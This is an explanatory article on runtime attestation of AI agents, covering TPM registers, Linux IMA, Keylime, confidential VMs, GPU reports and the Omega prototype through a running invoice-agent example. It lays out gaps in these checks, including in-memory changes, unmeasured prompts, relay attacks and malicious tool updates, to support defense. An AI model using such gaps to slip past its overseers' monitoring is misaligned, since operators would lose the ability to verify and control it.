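# Runtime attestation of deployed AI agents at host and protocol level

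## What is runtime attestation of an AI agent?

Runtime attestation checks that a computer system is running approved software and settings while it is in service. A protected part of the system produces evidence about the system's state, and another party verifies that evidence before relying on it. Engineers first used attestation on servers, network equipment and phones. In 2025 and 2026, several drafts and research prototypes applied it to AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them call tools and act over many steps.

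Agents are harder to attest because their behaviour depends on which model answers, what standing instructions the model receives and which tools the agent can reach, as well as on the program files. Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026), in *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, point out that these settings can change while the program stays the same, and that they usually change more often than the underlying platform. So an overseer (anyone who checks the agent, from its operator to a regulator) can verify every program file and still not know what the agent is set up to do.

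### An example agent

For example, a company might use an agent to handle its invoices. The agent runs in a container, a packaged program with its own files and limited access to the rest of the machine, on a Linux server rented from a cloud provider. Inside the container, a Python program called the agent runtime coordinates the work. The model runs on its own provider's servers, and the runtime reaches it over an API. When an invoice arrives, the runtime sends it to the model with a list of tools and the system prompt, a text file of standing instructions. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool. The runtime carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the agent has paid the invoice or set it aside. One line of the system prompt forbids payments above €5,000 without a person's approval.

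The agent has four tools. Three use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format agents use to find and call tools. The mail tool reads and sends email, the supplier tool looks up bank details in the company's register, and the payment tool submits transfers to the bank. The fourth is a shell tool that lets the model run commands inside the container, for instance to turn a scanned page into text.

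The company's security team may review and approve all of this, but several parties control the pieces, and any piece can change the next day.

| Part | Who controls it | How it could change after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Server and Linux kernel | Cloud provider and the company's platform team | A system update, or an intruder with administrator rights |
| Container image | The company's engineers, building on a public base image | A rebuild that pulls in newer libraries |
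| Python agent runtime | Open-source maintainers and the company's engineers | A package update, or code the program fetches after it starts |
| System-prompt file | Finance staff | Anyone with write access edits the text |
| Model | The model provider | The provider serves a different model under the same name, or someone edits the model name in the settings |
| Mail tool | An independent developer who publishes the package | A new version that behaves differently |
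| Supplier tool | The purchasing department | A new or altered tool on the department's server |
| Payment tool | The bank | The same, on the bank's server |
| Shell tool | The runtime's code, while the model picks each command | A command installs or overwrites a program |

In a well-known case of an edited prompt, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, without authorisation on 14 May 2025. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the edit happened at about 3:15 in the morning. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok then began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa.

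A tool can change after it has been reviewed. An outside developer published a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email. According to SC Media, the first 15 versions contained no malicious code, and the next one silently copied every message to an outside address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version, 1.0.16, to 17 September 2025. A reviewer would have been right to approve version 1.0.15. Tools that aren't malicious can also change while in use. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a standard notification that a tool server sends to its clients when its list of tools changes.

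### Digests, signatures, nonces and one full exchange

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, computes from a file or message. The same file always yields the same digest, changing one character changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. On Monday the security team computes the digest of the approved prompt file and stores it as a reference value. On Thursday someone computes the digest again and compares it with the stored value.

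An intruder who controls the container could send Monday's digest on Thursday. Digital signatures and nonces prevent much of this kind of deception. A private key produces the signature and a matching public key checks it, so a valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checking side sends out and expects back inside the signed message, so an old message can't pass as a new one. Neither helps if the intruder can use the signing key or feed false measurements to the signer. The key and the measuring program must therefore be kept where the agent cannot reach them, often with the help of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements and signs them with a key it does not release.

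*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the usual vocabulary for describing how these pieces fit together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. It is an informational document, although people often call it a standard, and it defines roles but prescribes no message format. The *attester* produces evidence about itself, the *verifier* judges the evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the verdict. Suppose the bank wants to know the state of the invoice agent before accepting a transfer. The company's server is then the attester, the bank is the relying party, and a service that the bank trusts is the verifier. With a nonce, the exchange runs as follows.

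1. The bank asks the verifier for a nonce and relays it to the company's server. The verifier notes the time.
2. On the server, a measuring program outside the container computes digests of the container image, the runtime's files and the prompt file, and reads the model name from the settings.
3. The server puts the measurements and the nonce into one message and signs it with the protected key. This signed message is the evidence.
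4. The server sends the evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
5. The verifier checks the signature. It trusts the key because an *endorser*, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches for it. It then checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The verifier signs a verdict, the *attestation result*, and returns it. The bank applies its own policy: it may accept the transfer, accept only small ones, or refuse.

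RFC 9334 calls this arrangement the background-check model. In the alternative, the passport model, the attester collects the verdict from the verifier and shows it to several relying parties in turn. The relying parties do not have to contact the verifier, but they may act on an older verdict.

Two details decide how much the bank has learned. One is where the reference values come from. If the company supplies them, a match tells the bank that the agent is the one the company approved, and the bank still has to judge whether that approval was any good. The other is the age of the measurements. The verifier accepts evidence as fresh when

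*time of appraisal − time the nonce was sent < threshold.*

If the verifier sends a nonce at 12:00:00 and appraises the evidence at 12:00:02, the evidence passes a ten-second threshold. But the nonce only shows when the server signed the evidence, so the evidence would also pass if the measuring program had computed the prompt's digest on Monday and the server signed it on Thursday. To address this, Birkholz and colleagues describe having the attester also report how long the value existed before it went into the evidence. The verifier then adds that delay to the elapsed time before comparing it with the threshold. This works only if the verifier trusts the attester to report the delay accurately.

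So far there are only proposals for what evidence about an agent might contain. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) outlines a token that carries a nonce, the name of the agent software, a digest of the model's weights and a reference to a list of the software the agent depends on. For a model behind a cloud API, like the invoice agent's, the profile suggests a model identifier that the verifier can match against a statement from the provider.

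Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of such an exchange in which the signed message also covered the digest of a record of the agent's actions. Correct measurements with a fresh nonce passed. When he changed the digest that stood for the model, the signature remained valid but the comparison with the reference value failed. An old signed message replayed against a new nonce failed the freshness check, and a forged action record did not match the signature. The run used a software imitation of a TPM on one workstation and an invented digest instead of a real model file, so it shows that the logic works but provides little evidence of resistance to an attacker.

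### Who is calling, what is running, what it is doing

When a bank receives a request to transfer €4,800 to a supplier, it can ask who sent the request, what software and settings produced it, and whether this particular transfer is in order. Each question needs different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

Ordinary authentication identifies the caller. The agent's server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. But "the agent's identity" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running process or container, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent. A certificate for the invoice agent's container identifies the connected container but doesn't show what the prompt file contains.

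Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured the difference between checking an agent's credentials and checking what it is running. They simulated a federation of organisations whose agents handle student records, attacked it in 14 ways, and added one group of checks at a time. For most attacks they ran 75 trials across five older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, with a panel of models judging whether the attack had been stopped. When they swapped the agent's model for another, the checks on keys and certificates stopped none of the attempts, since the key and certificate had not changed. Comparing the running model with the approved one stopped all of them. The share of system prompt edits that were stopped rose from 27%, when the only barrier was the model's own refusal, to 100% with the added checks.

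Those 100% figures follow almost directly from the design, because the experimenters introduced a difference and then checked for it. The comparison ran inside the same process as everything else, without signed reports, and it identified the approved tool by its module and function name. A poisoned update could have passed if it kept both names, as a new version of a package ordinarily would. The experimenters also released a separate software package in which the caller's server signs a report, and they acknowledge that a compromised server could falsify it.

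In another of their attacks, one organisation's agent told a second organisation to mark a student as graduated. The agent was correctly identified and running its approved configuration, so the identity and configuration checks rightly let the request through. A rule that examined each database write stopped 71% of such attempts, up from 16% without it. The invoice agent could likewise pay a fraudulent invoice while all its files were as approved. Otsuka and colleagues explain more generally that a credential establishing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Mihalcea and colleagues add that a "valid" verdict means the evidence is authentic and correctly signed, but does not by itself make the system secure.

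Attestation can cover what an agent does as well as what software is running. RFC 9334 allows evidence to include telemetry, meaning records of activity, and *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. Attestation differs from monitoring in what backs the record. If the invoice agent's runtime logs its payments and the company reads the log, that is monitoring, and the company has to trust the runtime. Signing the log does not remove the need for that trust because, as Sokolov argues, the signature proves that a key held by the runtime produced the record, but not what the runtime was. The log becomes attestation evidence when an outside party can check that an approved program, which the agent could not tamper with, recorded the actions.

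### Start-up checks and checks in service

Much existing attestation happens once, when a machine boots or a program starts. A program can pass at boot and later load unauthorised code or begin sending data out, and the evidence from boot will show neither. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US non-profit MITRE and two companies, describes this weakness. Its framework verifies the hardware and stored software mainly at start-up and deployment, then collects evidence about running behaviour at regular intervals.

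Suppose the invoice agent's container starts at 8:00 and every digest matches. At 11:00 someone deletes the €5,000 limit from the prompt file. The runtime rereads the file for each invoice, so it follows the new text from then on. The 8:00 evidence is still accurate for 8:00, but it does not cover this change. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025) notes that an agent's model, tools and policies may all change while a network connection stays open, so a check made when the connection opened does not cover later changes. It proposes demanding fresh evidence over the existing connection just before a high-impact action such as a payment. A working-group draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), takes up this proposal. A change can still happen between the check and the action, so the timing and frequency of checks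 also matter.

### Host level and protocol level

An overseer can gather evidence at two levels. At the *host level*, the overseer can measure files, processes, network connections, and programs' requests to the operating system on the machine that runs the agent. At the *protocol level*, the overseer can read the messages that the agent exchanges with its model, its tools and other agents. Reading those messages usually requires a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools or model that can record and block messages.

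The host-level record of the €4,800 transfer shows that at 14:02:10 the Python process in the invoice container, started from an image with a known digest, opened an encrypted connection to the bank's address, sent about two kilobytes and received a short reply. At protocol level, the same event is an MCP message that calls the payment tool with the supplier's name, an account number and the amount as arguments, followed by the bank's confirmation. The host record ties the event to a program and its files, while the MCP message shows that it was a payment, to whom and for how much.

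The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions and the opening handshake, so an overseer reading MCP traffic can no longer run a one-time check at the start of a session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the client supports, and clients should also identify themselves in each request. These self-reported names are useful for sorting records, but they don't prove a client's identity without a signature or some other proof.

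### Who does the checking

Spina and colleagues distinguish four kinds of overseer by what they want to know. A cloud provider asks whether its physical machines run known-good firmware. A customer who rents a machine asks whether it is genuine and started from the image the customer chose. The operator of an application, here the invoice company, asks whether its containers, models and dependencies are unmodified and behaving as expected. An end user asks whether the service about to receive their data is what it is claimed to be and stays that way for the whole session. In our example there is also a partner organisation, the bank, which has to decide about each request separately. Auditors reconstruct past events, perhaps months later, from whatever records others have kept. Regulators and other governance bodies may also want evidence, and Mihalcea's draft includes a case in which such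 a body does the verifying itself, to make sure an agent takes no harmful action.

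## Which files, images and settings can a host measure?

A host can compute a digest of any file it stores, and of the firmware and kernel it started from. But it measures only what its operator has configured it to measure, and common rules for Linux servers cover compiled programs far better than they cover prompts or Python code. Because an intruder could alter the measuring program, measurement has to begin with the first software that runs at power-on.

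### From firmware to application

When the invoice agent's server starts, it runs the firmware, the bootloader, the Linux kernel, and then ordinary programs such as the container software. Before handing over control, the firmware measures the bootloader by computing a digest of it and writing the digest to a boot log. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, which then measures program files as it loads them. To rely on the digest that the kernel computed for the Python interpreter, an overseer first has to check the digest of the bootloader and then that of the kernel.

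Nothing measures the start of the chain, so the overseer needs some other reason to trust it. *Attestation Security*, from the documentation of the open-source attestation system Keylime, gives the example of a physical server with a separate management chip that lets only authentic firmware load. A virtual machine in a public cloud typically has no equivalent, so the customer has to trust the provider.

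Many machines also use Secure Boot, in which the firmware will not start a bootloader that lacks a valid signature from an authorised vendor. An old version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature, so Keylime's developers recommend also checking the bootloader's digest, which identifies the exact version, against a list of up-to-date versions.

### TPM registers

The boot log is ordinary data, and an intruder with administrator rights could delete a line from it. The TPM makes the deletion detectable. It contains a set of registers, called Platform Configuration Registers, and software cannot simply write a value of its choice into them. Software can only *extend* a register with a new measurement, and the TPM then computes

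*new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ measurement)*

where ‖ stands for joining the two values end to end. Restarting the machine clears the registers.

Suppose a log has three entries, with the digests *m₁* for the Python interpreter, *m₂* for a program that nobody approved and *m₃* for an encryption library. Writing H for SHA-256 and *R₀* for the starting value, the register takes these values in turn:

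*R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ m₁)*

*R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂)*

*R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃)*

The intruder deletes the middle entry and sends the verifier the other two, along with the TPM's signed register value. The verifier recalculates the register value from the shortened log and gets H(R₁ ‖ m₃), but the TPM's value is H(R₂ ‖ m₃), so the verifier rejects the log. The intruder can't return the register to R₁, and nobody knows a practical way to find a further measurement that would turn R₃ into the value calculated from the shortened log. Restarting the server would clear the register, but the kernel would log the unapproved program again the next time it ran.

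This protects against removing entries but not against adding them. Keylime's developers warn that the TPM does not check which program sends it a measurement, so other software on the machine can append entries. An entry for the approved interpreter therefore doesn't prove that the interpreter ran. Added entries matter little when the aim is to detect unapproved software, because the genuine entries stay in the log.

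### What Linux records, and when

The Linux kernel measures files with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *PDRIMA* (2025), a proposal for measuring software on ARM processors, dates IMA to 2004. In *TPM-Attest*, Gedela and Yaswanth (2026) use it to check gaming computers for cheating software. They report that when the kernel starts a program or loads a shared library, IMA computes the file's digest, adds it to a log and extends TPM register 10. The log's first entry summarises the boot registers, which links the record of files to the record of how the machine started.

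The host measures the files that the operator's rules select. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* gives demonstration rules that cover programs when they start, files that a process loads as code, and kernel modules. The rules exclude logs, temporary files and the layered file system that containers commonly use. An operator who copied them unchanged would get a good record of the server but almost no information about the invoice agent.

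Removing the exclusion for containers would help only partly. The Python interpreter is a compiled program, so IMA would measure it. But the interpreter reads the agent runtime's Python files as ordinary data, and none of the demonstration rules covers ordinary reads. The prompt and the settings file go unmeasured for the same reason.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes an experiment with broader rules, which measured every file that the administrator account read and every file that anyone executed. Those rules would catch a changed prompt if the agent runtime ran under the administrator account, though a careful operator would avoid that. IMA rules can also select files by user or security label, so the company could write one for the files that configure the agent. *PDRIMA* lists research extensions that handle containers separately or measure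 text files, and notes that all of them still depend on an intact kernel.

IMA measures a file when something uses it, not when someone edits it. In an example from Keylime's documentation, the user runs a copy of a small Linux tool, adds one byte to the file and runs it again. The log then holds two entries for the same file, with different digests. If the user hadn't run the tool again, the log would have shown only the old digest. The log records what the machine loaded, which may differ from what the file contains now.

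### How Keylime checks the log

Keylime automatically compares such a log with a list of approved files. According to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it. It is now an open-source project under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. A client program runs on each machine, a registrar keeps the public keys of the machines' TPMs, and a separate verifier checks the evidence. One round of checking goes as follows.

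1. The verifier sends the Keylime client a nonce and a list of the registers it wants to see, a request that *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes.
2. The client asks the TPM for a *quote*, a signed statement of the register values that includes the nonce. It sends the quote to the verifier together with the IMA log.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then recalculates register 10 from the log, as in the three-entry example, and compares the result with the signed value.
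4. The verifier looks up each log entry in a *runtime policy*, which lists file paths and the digests it will accept for each.

A single unlisted file is enough for a machine to fail attestation. Keylime's documentation suggests a test in which someone runs a new script as administrator. The verifier reports 781 good entries and one file that is not on the list, marks the machine as failed and stops polling it. Other systems can act on that result. In the 2019 bare-metal experiment, Keylime detected an unlisted script in under one second and revoked the server's network key, which cut it off from the other servers after about three seconds in total. Those times come from an early version of Keylime on the hardware of the time.

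Gedela and Yaswanth report more recent timings for their system, measured on one desktop computer with about 8,000 log entries. The first attestation took 15 seconds, including 12.2 seconds to read and hash the log. Later rounds reused most of that work and took about 3 seconds. The TPM took 2.1 seconds to produce the quote, so shortening the log would not have made repeat checks much faster.

The verdict is only as reliable as the list of accepted digests. An operator can build the list from a clean machine or from the files in a software repository. *Kettle* (2026), which describes a system for proving how software was built, lists one acceptable measurement for each signed release and notes that the list itself needs a trustworthy origin. Keylime can also accept any file signed with an approved key, so the operator doesn't have to list every digest. But according to its documentation,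 signatures do not protect against someone renaming a signed file or replacing it with an older signed version.

Keylime reports an unapproved program after it has started. In *PS-UIE* (2026), a design for protected virtual machines, a separate monitor checks each program's digest against a signed policy when the program is executed, so that unapproved programs can be blocked. A counter in each policy prevents an intruder from reinstalling an outdated policy.

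### Container images

A container image consists of layers of files and a manifest that lists the digest of each layer. The manifest's digest therefore covers every file in the image, including the Python files that IMA's usual rules leave out. It also covers the mail tool if the company's engineers built that tool into the invoice agent's image.

Spina and colleagues combine three checks on an image. The verifier compares the manifest's digest with an approved list, checks the signature that the company's build system put on the image, and reads a software bill of materials, which is a signed list of the image's components and their versions. The verifier confirms that every component in the bill of materials is present at the stated version, and uses the IMA boot log to confirm that nothing unlisted has loaded. It can optionally look up the components in a database of known vulnerabilities.

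These checks would have given different results for the malicious email package postmark-mcp. Suppose the engineers rebuild the invoice agent's image and the build system automatically picks up version 1.0.16. The image digest changes, so the verifier rejects the image until someone approves it. The signature is valid because the company's own build system produced it. The bill of materials correctly lists version 1.0.16, which would help a reviewer who already knew that the version was malicious, but it doesn't describe what the code does.

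The image digest covers only the image as the engineers shipped it. A running container normally has a writable layer on top, and if the model uses the shell tool to install a program there, the digest stays the same. The host needs IMA, with rules that cover the container's files, to record that the new program ran.

### MITRE's three layers

The framework by Spina and colleagues sorts all this evidence into three layers, each with its own verdict.

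| Layer | What the host measures | When | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Hardware identity, firmware and boot chain | Mainly at start-up | Pass or fail |
| Image | Kernel, container images, configuration files and model files | At boot and at events such as a container starting | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Key tables inside the kernel, programs loaded since boot, and the activity of processes | At regular intervals | Pass, alert or fail |

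A failure in any layer makes the overall verdict a failure, and the overseer withdraws its trust, for instance by withholding encryption keys or blocking traffic. If no layer fails but the runtime layer gives an alert, the overall verdict is an alert, and the system keeps its access while the operator investigates. The alert exists because the runtime layer compares behaviour with a profile, and operators need time to correct that profile before enforcing it.

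An operator can leave a layer switched off, and that layer then has no effect on the verdict. A "pass" might therefore be based only on the platform and image layers, with no evidence about what has happened since the container started. The framework requires operators to disclose which layers are active, because an overseer needs to know this to interpret the result.

In the framework, the platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs, and the customer cannot override them. The customer sets the values for its own containers. An employee of the invoice company who has permission to deploy software could therefore approve a bad container, but not a modified kernel that would hide it.

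For AI systems, Spina and colleagues add a control for guardrail files (system prompts, filter rules and safety policies). IMA computes the digest of each file when the system loads it, and the verifier compares it with the approved value. If developers write a rule into the program's source code instead, the image digest covers it, but a mismatch shows only that something in the image has changed. The framework therefore recommends keeping guardrails in separate files, as the invoice company does with its prompt.

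The framework places this control in the image layer, where the host gathers evidence at boot and at container events, so an operator who followed the draft closely might not detect the 11:00 deletion of the €5,000 limit until the container restarted. To catch it sooner, the operator would have to measure the prompt each time the runtime reads a changed version and include that measurement in the regular runtime evidence. IMA can do this with a suitable rule.

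### Which edits change a digest?

Suppose the company sets up the host well, so that it measures the boot chain and the container image, and its IMA rules cover programs inside the container and reads of the prompt and settings files. Changes to the invoice agent would then have the following effects.

| Change | Digest that changes |
|---|---|
| The platform team installs a new kernel and restarts the server | The kernel's entry in the boot log |
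| Engineers rebuild the image with newer libraries | The image digest |
| The model installs and runs a compiled program through the shell tool | None of the existing ones, but IMA logs a new, unlisted file |
| Someone deletes the €5,000 limit from the prompt file | The prompt's digest, when the runtime next reads the file |
| Someone edits the model name in the settings file | The settings file's digest, when the runtime next reads it |
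| Someone edits the model name in a database | None |
| The runtime downloads Python code and runs it without saving it | None |
| The purchasing department alters the supplier tool on its own server | None |
| The model provider serves a different model under the same name | None |

The last two changes happen on other people's machines, so no rule on this host could detect them. If the company ran the model itself, the host could also measure the model's weights.

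A changed digest doesn't show how much the change matters. Removing the payment limit and correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt both produce a mismatch, so a person has to read the two versions to tell which change was made.

### What file measurements miss

Agents rely heavily on code that never exists as an approved file. Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss scripts that a program loads dynamically and code that it generates while running, both of which are common in Python and similar languages that AI systems often use. The invoice agent's shell tool is an extreme case, because the model writes new commands for every job. Whatever those commands are, the host may record that an approved interpreter with the right digest ran. The framework recommends watching how such programs behave as well as measuring their files.

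Settings stored outside files create a similar problem. The company might keep the payment limit in a database so that finance staff can change it through a web page, or the runtime might assemble each prompt in memory from several sources. The runtime could compute and report a digest of the finished prompt, but the overseer would have to trust the runtime to report it correctly. Spina and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for documents and databases that an AI system reads while running. The operator signs a list of authorised sources, and the host flags connections to any others. The host checks where the text comes from but not what it contains.

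The third gap is that a process can change in memory after IMA has measured its file. Gedela and Yaswanth tested this with six attacks on a demonstration game. Their system blocked the four that used altered files, an edited log, a replayed report or an imitation TPM, taking at most 15.3 seconds each. The two attacks that changed the running game's memory succeeded, as the researchers had predicted, because the file on disk stayed the same. An intruder who altered the invoice agent's runtime in memory would likewise leave its digest unchanged.

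The same experimenters also ran 500 attestation sessions, 100 for each of five kinds of tampering, and detected the tampering in all 500. This is good evidence that the software works as designed. But they chose kinds of tampering that the design should detect, and every session included tampering, so the test could not measure false alarms.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of checking just before an important action to programs that hand confidential data to a protected area of the processor. At the time of the request, a separate program on the host computes a digest of the application's code, and the TPM signs a value that combines this digest with the verifier's nonce. This prevents a fresh signature from being put on an old measurement, provided the kernel and the measuring program are intact.

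It also slows connection setup, which took a median of 1.3 seconds in the prototype, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. That delay would be acceptable before the invoice agent makes a bank transfer, but probably not before every message it sends to its model.

### False alarms after ordinary updates

Keylime treats a routine software update like tampering if its policy lists only the program's old digest. The update replaces the program file, IMA logs the new digest the next time the program runs, and the verifier marks the machine as failed.

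Ruffin, Wang and colleagues examined this problem in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, a 2025 case study of Keylime. As Sasaki and colleagues summarise it, the experiments showed that unexpected operating-system updates caused attestation to fail on machines with nothing wrong with them. The study also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection. Having the overseer generate policies dynamically, instead of using fixed ones, reduced these problems, but Sasaki and colleagues note that verification still relied on continuous online monitoring.

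*Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025), a conference talk from Red Hat, lists ways of handling system updates among the things that remote attestation needs before it is feasible. Some false alarms came from a bug in an earlier version of Keylime, which Red Hat has fixed. When a machine opened several measured files in quick succession, the verifier processed the new log entries incorrectly and failed the machine.

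An overseer can keep a policy current by generating it from the same source as the updates. Keylime's policy tool can read a local or remote software repository and list the digests of the files in its packages. An overseer could do this before the machines install anything, so that the new digests are already on the list when IMA reports them. But the overseer then accepts whatever the repository contains. If the company had built its policy automatically from the repository that supplied the mail tool, the malicious version's digest would already have been on the list.

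Agents make this harder because their prompts and settings change often. If the invoice company's finance staff reword the prompt every week, a fixed reference value will trigger an alarm every week, and the security team may start to ignore the alarms. The company could instead require a second person to approve each new prompt and add its digest to the policy before the file goes live, so that only approved edits pass the check. This works only if the people who can edit the prompt cannot also change the policy. Otherwise, someone could delete the €5,000 limit and approve the deletion themselves.

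## Why should an outside overseer believe the host, and how much can it see?

The invoice company can rely on its own measurements because it set up the machine that makes them, but the bank cannot. The company, or an intruder with the company's access, could run an altered agent and send a correctly signed list of approved digests. The bank therefore needs evidence from a part of the machine that the company cannot rewrite. A TPM is one such part. Another is a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. Unlike a TPM, a TEE also protects the agent's memory while the agent runs, but this protection hides the agent from many of the people who might want to watch it.

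### What a signed log leaves open

A signature on the agent runtime's payment record shows which key made it, but not which software held the key. If the company has swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the altered runtime still holds the key, and its records look like the old ones. Sokolov compares these records to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves. A flight recorder deserves more trust because its manufacturer seals it and independent investigators open it.

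His remedy, as in the small test described earlier, is to have the TPM sign a digest of the action's outcome together with the platform's measurements. A reviewer then judges separately whether the action was authorised, based on the record and the rules, and whether the platform was in its approved state. Sokolov is most interested in cases where the action looks authorised but the platform's measurements don't match the approved state. For instance, a €4,800 payment might carry a valid approval while the measurements show an unapproved model.

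The signed statement ties an outcome to a platform state, but it doesn't let a reviewer repeat the calculation. Models often generate text partly at random, and parallel arithmetic can give slightly different results even when the settings are fixed. The statement also can't reveal a payment that the runtime never recorded. Sokolov adds that hardware evidence doesn't remove the need for trust, since the reviewer now relies on the hardware manufacturer and on the verifier's independence.

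### How a processor produces a report

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX each protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. In their survey *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) consider these technologies better suited to moving an existing agent service into a protected environment than Intel's SGX, which protects only selected parts of a program. But an overseer has to trust more software than with SGX, including the operating system inside the virtual machine.

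If the company moved the invoice agent into a confidential virtual machine, a report would come about as follows.

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor's security hardware computes a digest of the software and settings that it starts with.
2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the cloud provider's own software cannot read it.
3. A verifier sends a nonce. Software inside the virtual machine passes the nonce to the security hardware and asks for a report. It can also supply a short value of its own choosing.
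4. The hardware puts the digest, the firmware version, the debugging status and the supplied values into a report, and signs it with a key rooted in the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, rejects firmware older than a set minimum, and compares the digest with the reference value.

The digest identifies the software the virtual machine started with, but gives little information about what that software is free to do. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that running software in a confidential virtual machine does not restrict its network connections or what it writes to disk. A verifier also has to know how the measured software behaves, either by reading its source code or by relying on an auditor who has read it.

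A TEE protects the virtual machine from the cloud provider, but the bank is worried about the company, which decides what goes into the virtual machine and may be able to log in to it. Spina and colleagues warn that an attacker with enough privilege inside a TEE can redirect kernel functions without changing the tables that basic integrity checks compare. So the bank should find out whether the measured software gives the company any way to alter the agent after it starts. Researchers have also published physical attacks on TEEs, so the evidence is weaker against someone with physical access to the server.

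### Reports from GPUs

If the company ran its own model, it would need a graphics processor (GPU), and an ordinary confidential virtual machine does not protect GPU memory. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU produces a separate report, signed under its manufacturer's keys, that lists its hardware model, firmware version and driver version and confirms that confidential mode is on.

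With two separate reports, an attacker could pair the processor's report from one machine with a GPU report from another. Spina and colleagues prevent this by deriving the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's nonce. For example, the nonce could be

*GPU nonce = H(key of the connection ‖ verifier's nonce)*

where H is a hash function. The verifier knows both inputs, so it can recalculate the value and reject a GPU report made for any other exchange. A server with eight GPUs has to produce eight such reports, and one failure fails the whole machine. The framework offers all this as guidance and does not require it, because manufacturers' designs are still changing.

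The invoice agent's model runs on its provider's servers, so any GPU report would have to come from the provider.

### Tying the report to the connection

In a relay attack, an intruder controls the server that the bank connects to and has access to a genuine, correctly configured TEE elsewhere. When the bank asks for a report, the intruder forwards the request to the TEE and passes its answer back. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the digest matches, but the bank is connected to the intruder's server.

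The framework from Spina and colleagues prevents it by including a digest of the connection's public key in the report. In TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, a server presents a certificate containing a public key and proves that it holds the matching private key. For an attested connection, the private key stays inside the TEE, and the software there supplies the digest of the public key as its value for the report. The bank computes the digest of the public key in the certificate it received and compares it with the one in the report.

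In the relay attack, the certificate contains the intruder's key while the report contains the genuine machine's key, so the bank closes the connection. The intruder could present the genuine machine's certificate instead, but could not complete the connection without that machine's private key.

The protection depends on that private key staying secret. An intruder who takes over the operating system inside the virtual machine may be able to copy the key if it is kept in ordinary memory, so Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose how they store it. They also require operators to disclose when the report arrives. Some designs deliver it while the two sides are still setting up the connection, and formal analysis has found relay attacks against some of these designs.

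Resuming a TLS session is another weak point, because the client can reconnect without repeating the full set-up, and the resumed session then relies on the old report. The framework's remedies include switching resumption off, limiting it to one attestation interval, and having the client ask for the current status before it sends anything. A gateway that decrypts the traffic breaks the binding, because the bank receives the gateway's key instead of the TEE's.

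### Omega: attesting an agent in layers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that applies these methods to a whole agent. It keeps the agent's code, its model and the rules on its behaviour inside one protected boundary. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine rather than giving each its own, because these machines take about 18 seconds to start and one AMD server can run only about 500 of them. It separates the agents with the processor's internal privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The system software and an orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their actions, run below it. The agents and the model run at the lowest level and can reach the network only through the software above them.

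The user first attests the platform. The processor's report covers the user's nonce, a digest of the GPU's report and a digest of a fresh public key, so one signature ties together the processor, the GPU and the encrypted channel the user is about to open. When the user first submits a task, Omega measures the agent's code, model and policy, and stores the digests in protected memory. After the task, it measures the user's input, the user's policy and the task's result. The final report combines these new digests with the stored ones.

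Bodea and colleagues timed each layer on a server with AMD processors and one H100 GPU, averaging over 100 runs.

| Layer | Time to attest | When Omega needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds | Once, before the user's first request |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | On first use, then stored |
| Agent code | 1.6 seconds | On first use, then stored |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | Every request |

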